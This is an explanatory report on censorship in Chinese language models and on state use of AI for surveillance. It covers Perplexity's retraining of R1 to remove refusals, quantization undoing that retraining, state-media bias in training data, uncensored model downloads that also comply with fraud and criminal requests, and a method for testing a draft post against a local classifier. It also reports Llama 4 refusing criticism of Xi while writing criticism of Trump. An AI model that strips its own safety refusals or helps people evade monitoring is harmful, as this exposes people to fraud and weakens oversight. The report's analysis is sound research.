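The best-known attempt to edit R1 is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity published in early 2025. eWeek quotes the company's AI team as saying that it could not use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity may have used more prompts than necessary, since Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples to make a small model censor answers about Taiwan, but Perplexity was covering far more subjects.

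The company then tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and other language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. On the model's download page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes it as fully "uncensored" and reports that it did as well as the original R1 on tests of maths and reasoning. But Perplexity designed both the training and the test for censorship, so the test could easily have missed subjects that the training had missed.

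Rager and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a method that searches for subjects a model refuses, without a fixed list. At 16 bits per weight, the model refused none of the politically sensitive subjects in their comparison. When they quantized it to 8 bits, it refused ten groups of these subjects. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described pro-democracy demonstrations by students, intellectuals and workers, while the 8-bit model apologised and declined.

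Rounding may have erased part of the retraining. Suppose a weight was 0.500 in the original model and retraining moved it to 0.503. If the smaller format stores values in steps of 0.01, both numbers become 0.50 and the change is lost. Rager and colleagues did not establish this as the cause. However, a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own service for developers had been running a quantized version, which was much more censored than the version the company had evaluated. Perplexity had fixed the service by 8 April 2025.

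That fix does not help people who quantize the model themselves, as most local users must. The 70-billion-parameter version takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is more than even a $6,000 laptop can hold in memory, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Local users therefore need to test the file they run rather than rely on a test of the full-precision model.

R1 1776 also did worse in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that a pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, gave several models 50 requests about politically sensitive subjects, and R1 1776 refused many of those in Chinese. He guessed that the training had not generalised from one language to another. But he ran the test before April, so if he used Perplexity's service, quantization could explain some of the refusals.

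The retraining applies only to the January 2025 version of R1, and DeepSeek's next version was stricter. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai tested DeepSeek's models on 50 sensitive questions. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of them in December 2024, the original R1 to 30% in January, and the R1 update of May 2025 to 2%, or one question. The update mostly gave stock official statements, although it remained fairly open in English. Somebody would have to repeat the retraining for each new release, and Perplexity's results with the January model do not show how well it would work on a stricter one.

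### State media in the training text

Removing refusals does little to reduce *training-data bias*, the slant a model acquires from training text that was censored or filled with state media. Waight and colleagues looked for the source of this slant in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use to train models. They compared its Chinese documents with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with that news.

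About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That was roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

A developer who left out government websites would still keep most of this material. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. The rest had spread to other pages through reposts and apps, so a reader or a filter might not distinguish them from ordinary writing.

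Companies may not have trained on the state media found in a public collection, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models directly. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and checked whether they could finish them. The models did so 3–10% of the time, at least as often as with phrases from general Chinese web text. The rate should have been close to zero if the models had never encountered the phrases.

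To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. After training on 6,400 state-scripted documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no change. State-scripted news had more effect than other Chinese media, and much more than general Chinese web text, so the slant did not come simply from training on more Chinese.

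With 64,000 documents, the change was easy to see. The original model had described China as an autocracy, but the retrained one described it as a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflected "people's democracy".

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority, advises caution about this result because the last documents used in training influence a model most. State media scattered through months of training would probably have less effect than the same documents added at the end.

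### Differences between languages and countries

Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment on commercial models because their training text is secret. Waight and colleagues asked these models the same questions in Chinese and English, and had nine people who could read both languages judge which answer was more favourable. They chose the Chinese-language answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, so the result for China does not simply reflect more polite answers in Chinese.

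The pattern also appeared in answers to 822 political questions that Chinese-speaking users had asked ChatGPT, this time with language models as judges. Claude 3 Opus judged Claude 3 Sonnet's answers and found the Chinese-language one more favourable to China's government in nearly 75% of comparisons, according to the newsletter article *State Media Influences LLM Responses*. When GPT-4o judged its own answers, the figure was around 68%.

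The researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries, choosing languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. This makes it easier to connect a language with a government, and excludes languages such as Arabic that many countries share. For countries with the worst press freedom, judges found Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the national language more favourable to those in power 75% of the time, compared with 54% for countries with good press freedom. The correlation could have other causes, since countries that control the press differ from the others in many ways, but it is what one would expect if state media had influenced the models.

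*Model Audit* repeated the Chinese and English comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that all of them were still more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. A small gap between languages does not mean that a model is neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, with the Chinese answer preferred in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. In English, it described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

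An answer like that contains no refusal to remove. Further training could probably correct it, since a few thousand documents were enough to push Llama 2 the other way. But the trainer would first have to notice the problem, and a list of 300 censored topics might not include how well the courts work. The student may not notice it either, because an answer that praises the courts in passing looks much like any other.

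### One question in two scripts

When a study compares a model's answers in Chinese and English, translation may have changed the question. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) avoided this in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* by asking each question in both simplified characters, used in mainland China, and traditional characters, standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar were the same, but a model receives different symbols, which it has learned from different collections of text.

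When asked in simplified Chinese characters about the Uyghurs, an ethnic group in China's Xinjiang region, ChatGPT described their farming, music and festivals, then mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in traditional characters, it wrote about concentration camps and genocide.

The researchers tested seven American models on more than 1,000 sensitive subjects, including terms censored on the Chinese internet and the names of 500 political prisoners. They also used 491 ordinary nouns as a control, and repeated every prompt ten times. To analyse the answers, they trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. When they checked it on news articles outside its training data, it labelled 93% of those from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of those from the Chinese edition of the New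 York Times as uncensored, an overall accuracy of 91%.

Ahmed and colleagues found evidence of bias in every model, though the classifier did not detect it in all of them. They also compared refusals, how opinionated the answers were, and which adjectives the models associated with each subject. When they asked in Chinese, the classifier found significantly more censored-looking text in simplified characters for four of the seven models. It found none for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even when they asked in English for an answer in Chinese.

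Some of the other evidence is weak. The researchers counted any significant difference in refusals as possible bias, but the models refused more often in traditional characters overall (9,835 times against 7,850), the opposite of what mainland censorship would suggest. They also ran eight tests on each model, and at the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased model would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one if the tests were independent. However, seven unbiased models would be very unlikely to all fail at least one. The classifier result for Llama 3.2, the only one of the seven that the researchers ran on their own machine, also suggests that a local user can encounter this bias in an American model too.

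A user who reads traditional characters can ask the same question in both simplified and traditional Chinese and compare the answers. This is free and doesn't require retraining the model.

### How widely altered models circulate

Many people download altered models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (the pages from which people download models), with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. By comparison, one standard model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, had 38.4 million downloads.

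The most common size among the altered models was about 8 billion parameters, and more than half came in a file format designed for ordinary computers. Retraining can also be cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Once a skilled person has altered a model, thousands of others can use it without having to learn how.

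These figures do not measure how many people wanted political answers. One of the search terms was "roleplay", and a model altered for erotic fiction would count the same as one altered to discuss Tiananmen.

Supply is concentrated too, with 20 accounts responsible for 85.8% of the downloads. Hugging Face could therefore cut off most of the supply by closing those accounts, but people would keep the copies they already have. The site is already blocked in China, and Sokhansanj notes that the government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. The student can probably get an original Qwen model at home more easily than an altered one.

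### Whether political and safety refusals can be separated

Critics object that many altered models also lose their protections against serious harm. A person who downloads one to read about 1989 may also get a model that will help with fraud. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals. The requests included fraud, disinformation and criminal instructions, although some were based on Chinese AI rules. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the originals with 19.2%.

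Defenders reply that a trainer can remove political refusals and keep the others. The evidence from Rager and colleagues supports part of this:

| Model (70 billion parameters) | Sensitive Chinese politics | Weapons and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| R1 1776, 8-bit | Refuses ten groups of subjects | Refuses |
| R1 1776, 16-bit | Refuses none of those ten | Unclear |
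| Llama 3.3 | Answers | Refuses |

Llama can answer political questions and still refuse dangerous ones, but that doesn't mean retraining can make a model like R1 do the same. The 8-bit version of R1 1776 kept its safety refusals, but it also kept most of its political ones, so it isn't evidence that safety refusals survive when political ones are removed. Perplexity chose political topics for its retraining, which could plausibly remove political refusals without affecting safety ones, but the tests it reports on its download page cover censorship, maths and reasoning, not safety. Settling the question would require giving the same model both political and dangerous requests before and after retraining.

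The boundary between political refusals and safety refusals is also unclear. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in the Oversight Board's study, the average refusal rate for requests to write political criticism was 34% for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping, and once explained that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. A trainer might remove that refusal as censorship or keep it as a warning that protects the user.

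People who only want to learn about history may not need an altered model, since an ordinary Llama model will discuss 1989 with its other protections in place. Gladstein's dissident, who wants a flyer written, has more reason to look for one. If Sokhansanj's 20 models are typical, most of the altered models she finds will also comply with dangerous requests.

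## How governments use language models for surveillance and censorship

A language model lets a censor sort posts by their meaning as well as by the words they contain. It can also rank posts for human reviewers, process languages that few censors can read, and combine scattered records about one person. Nearly all the public evidence comes from China. Companies there sell such tools, and police and prisons say they use them, but outsiders have rarely been able to test how well the tools work.

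### From keywords to meaning

A keyword filter looks for exact words. If "June 4" is on its list, it may block a post about a dentist appointment on that date but miss one that calls the day "May 35th", as Chinese internet users have long done. Censors can add that name to the list, but people then invent another.

A company can give a language model a whole post and an instruction in ordinary language. The model generates a label, such as the post's subject or level of risk, and another program uses the label to publish the post, block it or send it to a person for review. If the model's training text contained enough examples of people writing "May 35th" to refer to Tiananmen, the model can recognise the subject without a list of banned terms.

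*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) traces the market for such tools through procurement documents, company material and job advertisements. The Human Rights Foundation funded the study, which was written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. Baidu, the search company, sells a platform that checks text, images, sound and live video, and blocks, slows or queues material depending on how likely it is to break the rules. A customer might, for example, block everything the software rates above 95%, send anything between 60% and 95% to a reviewer, and publish the rest.

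Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a system that scores users as well as posts, with heavier penalties for people who repeatedly break the rules. The system can also check nicknames, group chats and internal announcements on workplace platforms. Eefung, a smaller competitor in the city of Changsha, sells monitoring software to governments and businesses, and advertises that one of its tools makes writing a report on public opinion more than ten times as efficient.

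*AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) ran real posts through an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. The system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors. The paper concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which helps a government even when the system misjudges individual posts.

### A leaked set of instructions

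Early in 2025, Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a collection of Chinese articles on an unsecured server. Global Voices puts its size at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. Each article came with the same instruction to a language model. According to China Media Project (2025), which analysed a small part of the collection, the instruction told the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and place the article in one of 38 categories.

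Most of the 38 categories were ordinary ones, such as sport and culture. The instruction gave the highest priority to military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, which can set off public anger. The only specific example in any category was Taiwan's political situation.

China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into two Chinese chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, and each returned a category in a format that other software can read. The instruction therefore works at least for sorting articles by subject. It did not require the chatbots to judge whether an article was true or critical of the government. Some articles fitted two categories. For instance, reports of officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs.

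The instruction's stated purpose was to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services". In China, customers of these services include local governments that want early warning of scandals and companies that want to protect their brands. Nobody has established who wrote the instruction or who the customer was. The server had links to Baidu, but China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from the company. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would make the state's control of information considerably more efficient and precise. The collection contains no record of anyone deleting a post because of a label.

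### Why companies still hire censors

Chinese companies still employ people to review posts. In about 100 job advertisements from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found employers asking for "political acumen" and sensitivity to news. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for office work in a large Chinese city. Software screens posts first, and the reviewers decide about satire, new slang and newly sensitive subjects. They also report the software's mistakes, and engineers use these reports to improve it.

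This arrangement probably lets each reviewer cover more posts, but there is no recent equivalent of the staffing ratio that King, Pan and Roberts obtained in 2013, so it is hard to tell how many people the software has replaced. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the overall cost of keeping order. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion.

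### Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages

A censor who reads only Chinese cannot review a post in Uyghur. Most commercial Chinese models are also poor at China's minority languages, because companies have little to gain from serving such small markets. China officially counts about 12 million Uyghurs, around 6 million Tibetans, around 6 million Mongolians, and 1.7 million ethnic Koreans. Some of these people cannot read their group's language.

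The Chinese government pays to develop language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. In 2023 its education ministry set up a laboratory for this at Minzu University in Beijing. The laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and sentiment in those languages across text, images and video. It also plans to monitor countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. Some of the four languages have many speakers abroad, including more than a million Uyghur speakers in Central Asia and Turkey.

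Ryan and colleagues found that the government was still developing most of these systems and had begun to test some. Meanwhile, companies were advertising for reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that software could not yet review text in these languages alone. People who write in them may therefore still have slightly more freedom than people who write in Chinese, but they would lose it if the laboratory succeeds.

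### Linking records about a person

Police forces often hold information about one person in several sources, such as camera footage, travel bookings and old case files. Chinese cities have spent years linking these records, mostly with older software. Language models may make the linked records easier to use, because an officer can ask a question in plain language and get a summary.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks police and city governments began announcing that they had adopted the company's models. Hangzhou added R1 to its "City Brain", a system that processes data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' family backgrounds, communications and risk reports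 into a "knowledge graph", a map of how people and facts are connected.

Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate. National policy favours AI, so a county police force looks modern if it announces that it has an AI system. These announcements are good evidence of what officials want, but weaker evidence of what their systems do.

Officials can also link records without a language model. The Human Rights Foundation summarises a New York Times investigation of an unsecured police dashboard, apparently built for the city of Zhangjiakou, with nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and people from Hong Kong and Taiwan. It combined passport details, addresses, personal relationships and finances with images from facial-recognition cameras. Some of the journalists listed had never been to the city. It is unclear how the police used the dashboard. The foundation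 warns that AI could in future make such a database easier to search.

### Planned, sold and shown to work

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what users of its hosted models type. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts the company banned because they appeared to be linked to the Chinese government. One user asked for promotional material for a social media "probe" that would search sites such as X, Facebook and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs.

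Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either tool. Other users asked who funded a critical X account and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and ChatGPT gave them only public information. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) mentions more accounts, probably from China, that asked for help designing monitoring systems.

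OpenAI calls its 2025 cases a "limited snapshot". It also uses them to support its argument that democracies should lead in AI, so it has an interest in publicising them. Still, it had direct access to the requests, which outside researchers rarely get.

The evidence for these tools varies a great deal:

| Tool | What the evidence establishes |
|---|---|
| Warning system for Uyghur travellers | Someone drafted a proposal |
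| Social media "probe" | Someone drafted plans and sales material |
| Opinion monitoring in minority languages | The state funds it and has begun some tests |
| Tencent's and Baidu's moderation systems | The companies sell them |
| DeepSeek in police and prison systems | Officials say they use it |
| Instruction for sorting articles | It works when pasted into a chatbot |
| One commercial censorship system | Researchers tested it, and it often disagreed with human censors |

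### Open weights in a police bureau

Governments can download open-weight models as easily as dissidents can. A police bureau that runs one on its own servers does not have to send case files to an outside company, and no supplier can read its questions, refuse them or close its account. This largely removes the risk Pan raised of being cut off, although the bureau would still have to obtain newer models as its copy became outdated.

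OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the best-documented case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. According to the reports, the operations used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The staff's tactics included forging documents and filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended.

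In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised China's treatment of people in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found one of the campaign's hashtags on several websites, though only in small numbers.

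A hosted model's refusal therefore did not stop the operation. It is not clear whether a local model took over the planning, since the staff could have done it themselves. The people who wrote the reports may also have exaggerated their own success. But OpenAI could ban this user's account, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba could not have withdrawn the copies of their models that the operation already had.

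For most of the other Chinese cases, the announcements do not make clear whether an agency runs downloaded weights or pays for a hosted service. Baidu sells a version of its censorship platform that customers can install on their own servers, evidently because some want to keep their data in-house, but this product does not depend on anyone publishing weights.

A police bureau also has better hardware than a private user. A government server can run DeepSeek's R1, which is far too large for our student's laptop. Sorting posts may not need such a large model, because the model is given the text to judge and has to recall few facts.

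The political training of Chinese models could make them less useful to police. Roberts told Truex that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it sometimes refused or made mistakes. But the tests by Naseh, Liu and their colleagues showed that a model that won't discuss a subject can often still summarise or label text about it. If it still refuses, police engineers can retrain it, as Perplexity did.

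### How censorship can weaken the censor's own models

A model learns to recognise forbidden posts from examples. If people are too frightened to write such posts, it has few examples to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, he found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, particularly during political crises.

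The problem matters most in a crisis. Suppose that for years hardly anyone in a city has written about its mayor, because doing so is dangerous. Then a scandal breaks, and thousands of people write about him, using jokes and nicknames they made up that morning. The software was trained on almost nothing like these posts, so it lets many of them through until human censors catch up.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment from an earlier draft of Yang's. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Training on more posts from censored platforms barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users would not.

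Free discussion on foreign platforms can therefore help Chinese censors. Law suggests that Chinese people on these platforms should write plainly, without the coded language they would use on Weibo, so that censors cannot collect examples of it. He also believes that foreign posts cannot make up for the missing data, because people write about politics differently outside China. His view is consistent with Farrell's account if foreign posts replace only some of the missing data.

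Newer models may have solved more of the problem. Yang's study was circulating by July 2023, before most of the tools described here, and large language models learn from web text written in many countries. China's rules make companies exclude foreign sites from a public chatbot's training text, but the rules would not obviously stop the police from using a model trained on those sites. Yang maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough. His argument is strongest for new kinds of protest. In November 2022, demonstrators against China's Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, so their signs had no words for a model to classify.

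### The arithmetic of false alarms

Finding a few organisers in a large population is difficult even with an accurate detector. Suppose that a city has a million people, of whom 1,000 are organising protests. A detector correctly flags 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

correct flags = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false flags = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 people flagged are organisers. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary people, but they outnumber organisers 999 to 1.

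The police can change the threshold at which the detector flags someone. A lower threshold catches more organisers and more innocent people, and a higher one catches fewer of both. With invented but plausible figures for two other settings, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
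| Middle (95% and 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| High (70% and 0.1%) | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better software cannot remove it, for three reasons. Dissidents are rare, so false alarms will outnumber them. People change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for. And local officials adjust the data to please their superiors, understating unrest when leaders want calm and exaggerating it when leaders want vigilance.

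In their account, wrongly flagged people become resentful and learn that obedience does not keep them safe. The government tightens its controls until the anger becomes dangerous, then abruptly loosens them, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's Covid health code, an app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red status could mean confinement at home. Protests spread in November 2022, and the government lifted most restrictions on 7 December.

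The example supports only part of the argument. People were protesting against lockdowns that affected nearly everyone, not just against an app's mistakes. In the worst scandal involving the health code, officials in Henan reportedly turned people's codes red in 2022 to stop them travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. The abuse was deliberate, so a more accurate system would not have prevented it.

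The detector is also more useful to the police if they use it only to decide whom to check. About one in 12 of the people it flags is an organiser, compared with one in 1,000 across the city. At half an hour per file, checking all 10,940 people flagged would take 5,470 hours, or a month's work for about 34 officers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help rulers sort leads for human review and identify people they already suspect, though they expect reviewers to become a bottleneck in a nationwide system.

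Human review helps innocent people only if the officer is free to disagree with the software. In Xinjiang, the authorities ordered police to follow an earlier surveillance system without question, although it had wrongly classified some people as high-risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, Shanghai prosecutors who want to drop a case that their AI system recommends prosecuting have to explain why and get approval. Because of this extra work, a busy prosecutor may find it easier to accept the recommendation.

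### Whether officials mind the mistakes

Pan told Truex that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to tolerate many false positives so that they avoid any false negatives. An official may lose his job for missing the organiser of a large protest but suffer no consequences for questioning 9,990 innocent people. On this view, he would choose the low threshold in the table and accept nearly 50,000 mistakes.

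She thinks public anger depends on how many people the mistakes affect and how badly. The lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of the population, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of a city's residents leaves the other 99% alone, and many of them may like a system they associate with less street crime. If the errors fall mostly on one minority, as in Xinjiang, the majority may never encounter them.

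Roberts adds that a more accurate system might cause less anger and so be easier for a government to keep. The dilemma Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would remain, but at a level the government could tolerate. Their argument is stronger against the idea that AI can predict every protest than against the idea that it makes repression cheaper.

A state with extensive surveillance may still have to resort to force. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that Iran's AI-assisted street cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent the mass protests of January 2026. They attribute the government's survival to extreme violence.

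### What officials can see of an offline user

None of these systems can monitor what a person asks a model on a disconnected laptop. Unless someone searches the student's laptop or has put monitoring software on it, the police can only guess that she has been asking about 1989. Roberts expects most people's questions to go to a few hosted services, where they would be easier to monitor.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments benefit when people think surveillance is more powerful than it is, because people then censor themselves even where nobody is watching. For example, a student who believes the police can see everything may never open a locally run model.

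What the student does online afterwards is as visible as before. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a private joke about the conversation. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. If the student sends a friend the model's account of Tiananmen, her message could disappear in the same way, and the platform could add it to her record.

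Rewording a message is less likely to get it past a language model than past a list of keywords. But when a censor relies on a model that anyone can download, a writer can test her draft on a copy first. She could run DeepSeek on her own machine, give it the draft with an instruction like the leaked one, and revise until the label changes. The result would be only a rough guide, because the real system may use another model, a different instruction and a threshold she doesn't know. It may also take into account who she is and what she has posted before.

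## State control of the device and penalties for the user

A government that can't see what someone types on a disconnected laptop can still try to control the laptop or punish its owner. *Device control*, meaning state power over the phone or computer, is strong enough in North Korea to stop almost anyone from running a local model on a phone. Other governments control devices less tightly and rely more on searches and the threat of punishment.

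### North Korean phones

North Korean smartphones run an altered version of Android and connect only to a closed national network. Williams and Schiess studied a North Korean phone and tablet in *Project Reveal*. When someone copies a file onto one of these devices, the device first checks that the file is a permitted type, such as a photo, a document or an app. It then looks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The government signs official apps and media, and each device signs the photos and documents its owner creates. The device deletes any file that fails either check.

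Installing a language model would almost certainly fail, though Williams and Schiess did not try it. People usually download models for home use in a format called GGUF, which is not on the list of permitted file types. Renaming the file as a document would get it past the first check but not the second. The app that runs the model would also need a signature.

A few people have got around these controls. Two North Koreans who later left the country described gaining full control of a phone by connecting it to a laptop with a cable and installing a program. One, a university student, succeeded on his third attempt. The method stopped working on phones sold after about 2017, probably because the state's engineers blocked the cable connection.

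The other had worked in China as a programmer for a state enterprise. He said that the government encourages such workers to bring back hard drives full of foreign data, and that they usually hide some for themselves. A language model could enter the country in the same way.

Even on an unlocked phone, a conversation with a model might not stay private. An app called Trace Viewer takes screenshots that the user cannot delete. One phone the BBC examined took a screenshot every five minutes (Fortune, 2025). When the Wall Street Journal tested a phone made in 2023, typing South Korea's official name produced only the words "banned term" (Wikitree, 2026). The phone could therefore censor a question before it reached the model.

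### Red Star computers

*Exploring North Korea's Surveillance Technology* (Grunow and Schiess, 2017) reports that the country's Red Star operating system for computers adds a hidden mark to media files to identify the computer. If one user passes a photo to another, the second computer adds its own mark. Investigators who seize the photo can then work out who had it and in what order.

The marks help the police trace a file but do not stop anyone from opening it. Red Star does not mark programs, and users can install their own software, so a local model could probably run on a powerful enough Red Star computer. Hackaday (2015) reports that the system restarts if someone alters system files, but this protects the monitoring software and does not block new programs.

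Grunow and Schiess studied a version from about 2013, so a newer one may be stricter. In any case, most North Koreans do not own a computer.

### The inspection app in Xinjiang

In 2017, officials in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, told residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi on their phones. A 2018 analysis for the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports anti-censorship software, found that the app calculated a checksum, or *hash*, for each file it scanned. The app compared these hashes with a list of hashes of banned files and prompted the user to delete any files that matched. It also sent unencrypted details of the phone and its files to a server.

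This method could easily detect a popular model, because everyone who downloads the same file gets the same hash. Officials would first have to add that hash to the list, and there is no evidence that they have. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so a user could avoid a match without affecting the model's answers. A 4-gigabyte file might still look suspicious to an inspector.

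Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that police in Urumqi searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months in 2017 and 2018. They found files from a police list on about 1,400 phones, or roughly 0.1%. More than half of the different files found appeared to be common religious material. A separate police app flagged people who used any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and VPNs. Police could add programs for running local models to such a list of tools.

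### Required apps and app stores

Since September 2025, Russia has required sellers to preinstall MAX, a messaging app from the Russian company VK, on new phones and tablets. MAX does not use end-to-end encryption, which would prevent the company from reading messages, and its privacy policy allows the company to share data with the authorities.

MAX normally could not read a conversation with a local model in another app, because Android and iOS keep each app's private files separate. It might be able to detect that a particular app is installed, but published analyses of MAX do not appear to have found it checking for language models. If a user pastes a model's answer into a MAX chat, the company that runs MAX can read it.

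Governments can also ask Apple and Google to remove apps from their stores. Apple removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, and more than 100 AI chatbot apps in August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect. Removals most affect iPhone users in China, because they generally have to install apps from Apple's store. The Chinese government could ask Apple to remove every app that runs downloaded models. Some users would get around this with a foreign Apple account, and people who already had an app could normally keep it.

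Android users can often install an app from a file that a friend sends them, and laptop users do not need an app store.

### Phone searches

Police can also inspect a device by hand. *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) reports that North Korean agents stop people in the street and read their text messages. Removing a memory card before an inspection may not help, because the phone keeps its screenshots and browsing history. However, people who are caught can often pay a bribe.

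Soldiers in Myanmar have checked phones for VPNs at roadblocks, and police in Moscow read people's messages during the anti-war protests of 2022. An officer searching a phone might not recognise a local model, since its app looks much like any other chatbot. He would learn more by reading the saved conversations.

Chinese police also have software that copies a phone's contents. In 2025 the security company Lookout described one such tool, Massistant, which officers install on a seized phone to collect messages, photos, contacts and location records. Lookout did not report that Massistant searches for language models, but an investigator who has the phone could look for them.

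Searching devices by hand takes too long to cover a whole population. At five minutes each, the 11 million searches in Urumqi would have taken more than 900,000 hours, or a year's work for about 460 officers. A government without automatic tools has to choose whom to search, and AI-based monitoring may help it choose.

### Penalties for users

Penalties may discourage people even when the police have little chance of catching them. Several countries already punish conduct similar to obtaining or using a local model:

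| Country | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| China | Using an unapproved VPN | Warning, or a fine of up to 15,000 yuan |
| Russia | Deliberately seeking listed "extremist" material online | Fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles |
| Iran | Having an unlicensed Starlink terminal for personal use | Six months to two years in prison |
| Myanmar | Providing a VPN without permission | Up to six months in prison |
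| North Korea | Watching South Korean or American media | Five years of forced labour, by one account |

North Korea's 2020 law against foreign culture also punishes people who install a "phone manipulation program". Williams and Schiess give the sentence as three months of labour, but describe this as the minimum in one place and the maximum in another. Someone whose phone lacks the state's blocking software can be fined 50,000 to 100,000 won. The government can therefore punish people for altering a device even if inspectors find nothing forbidden on it.

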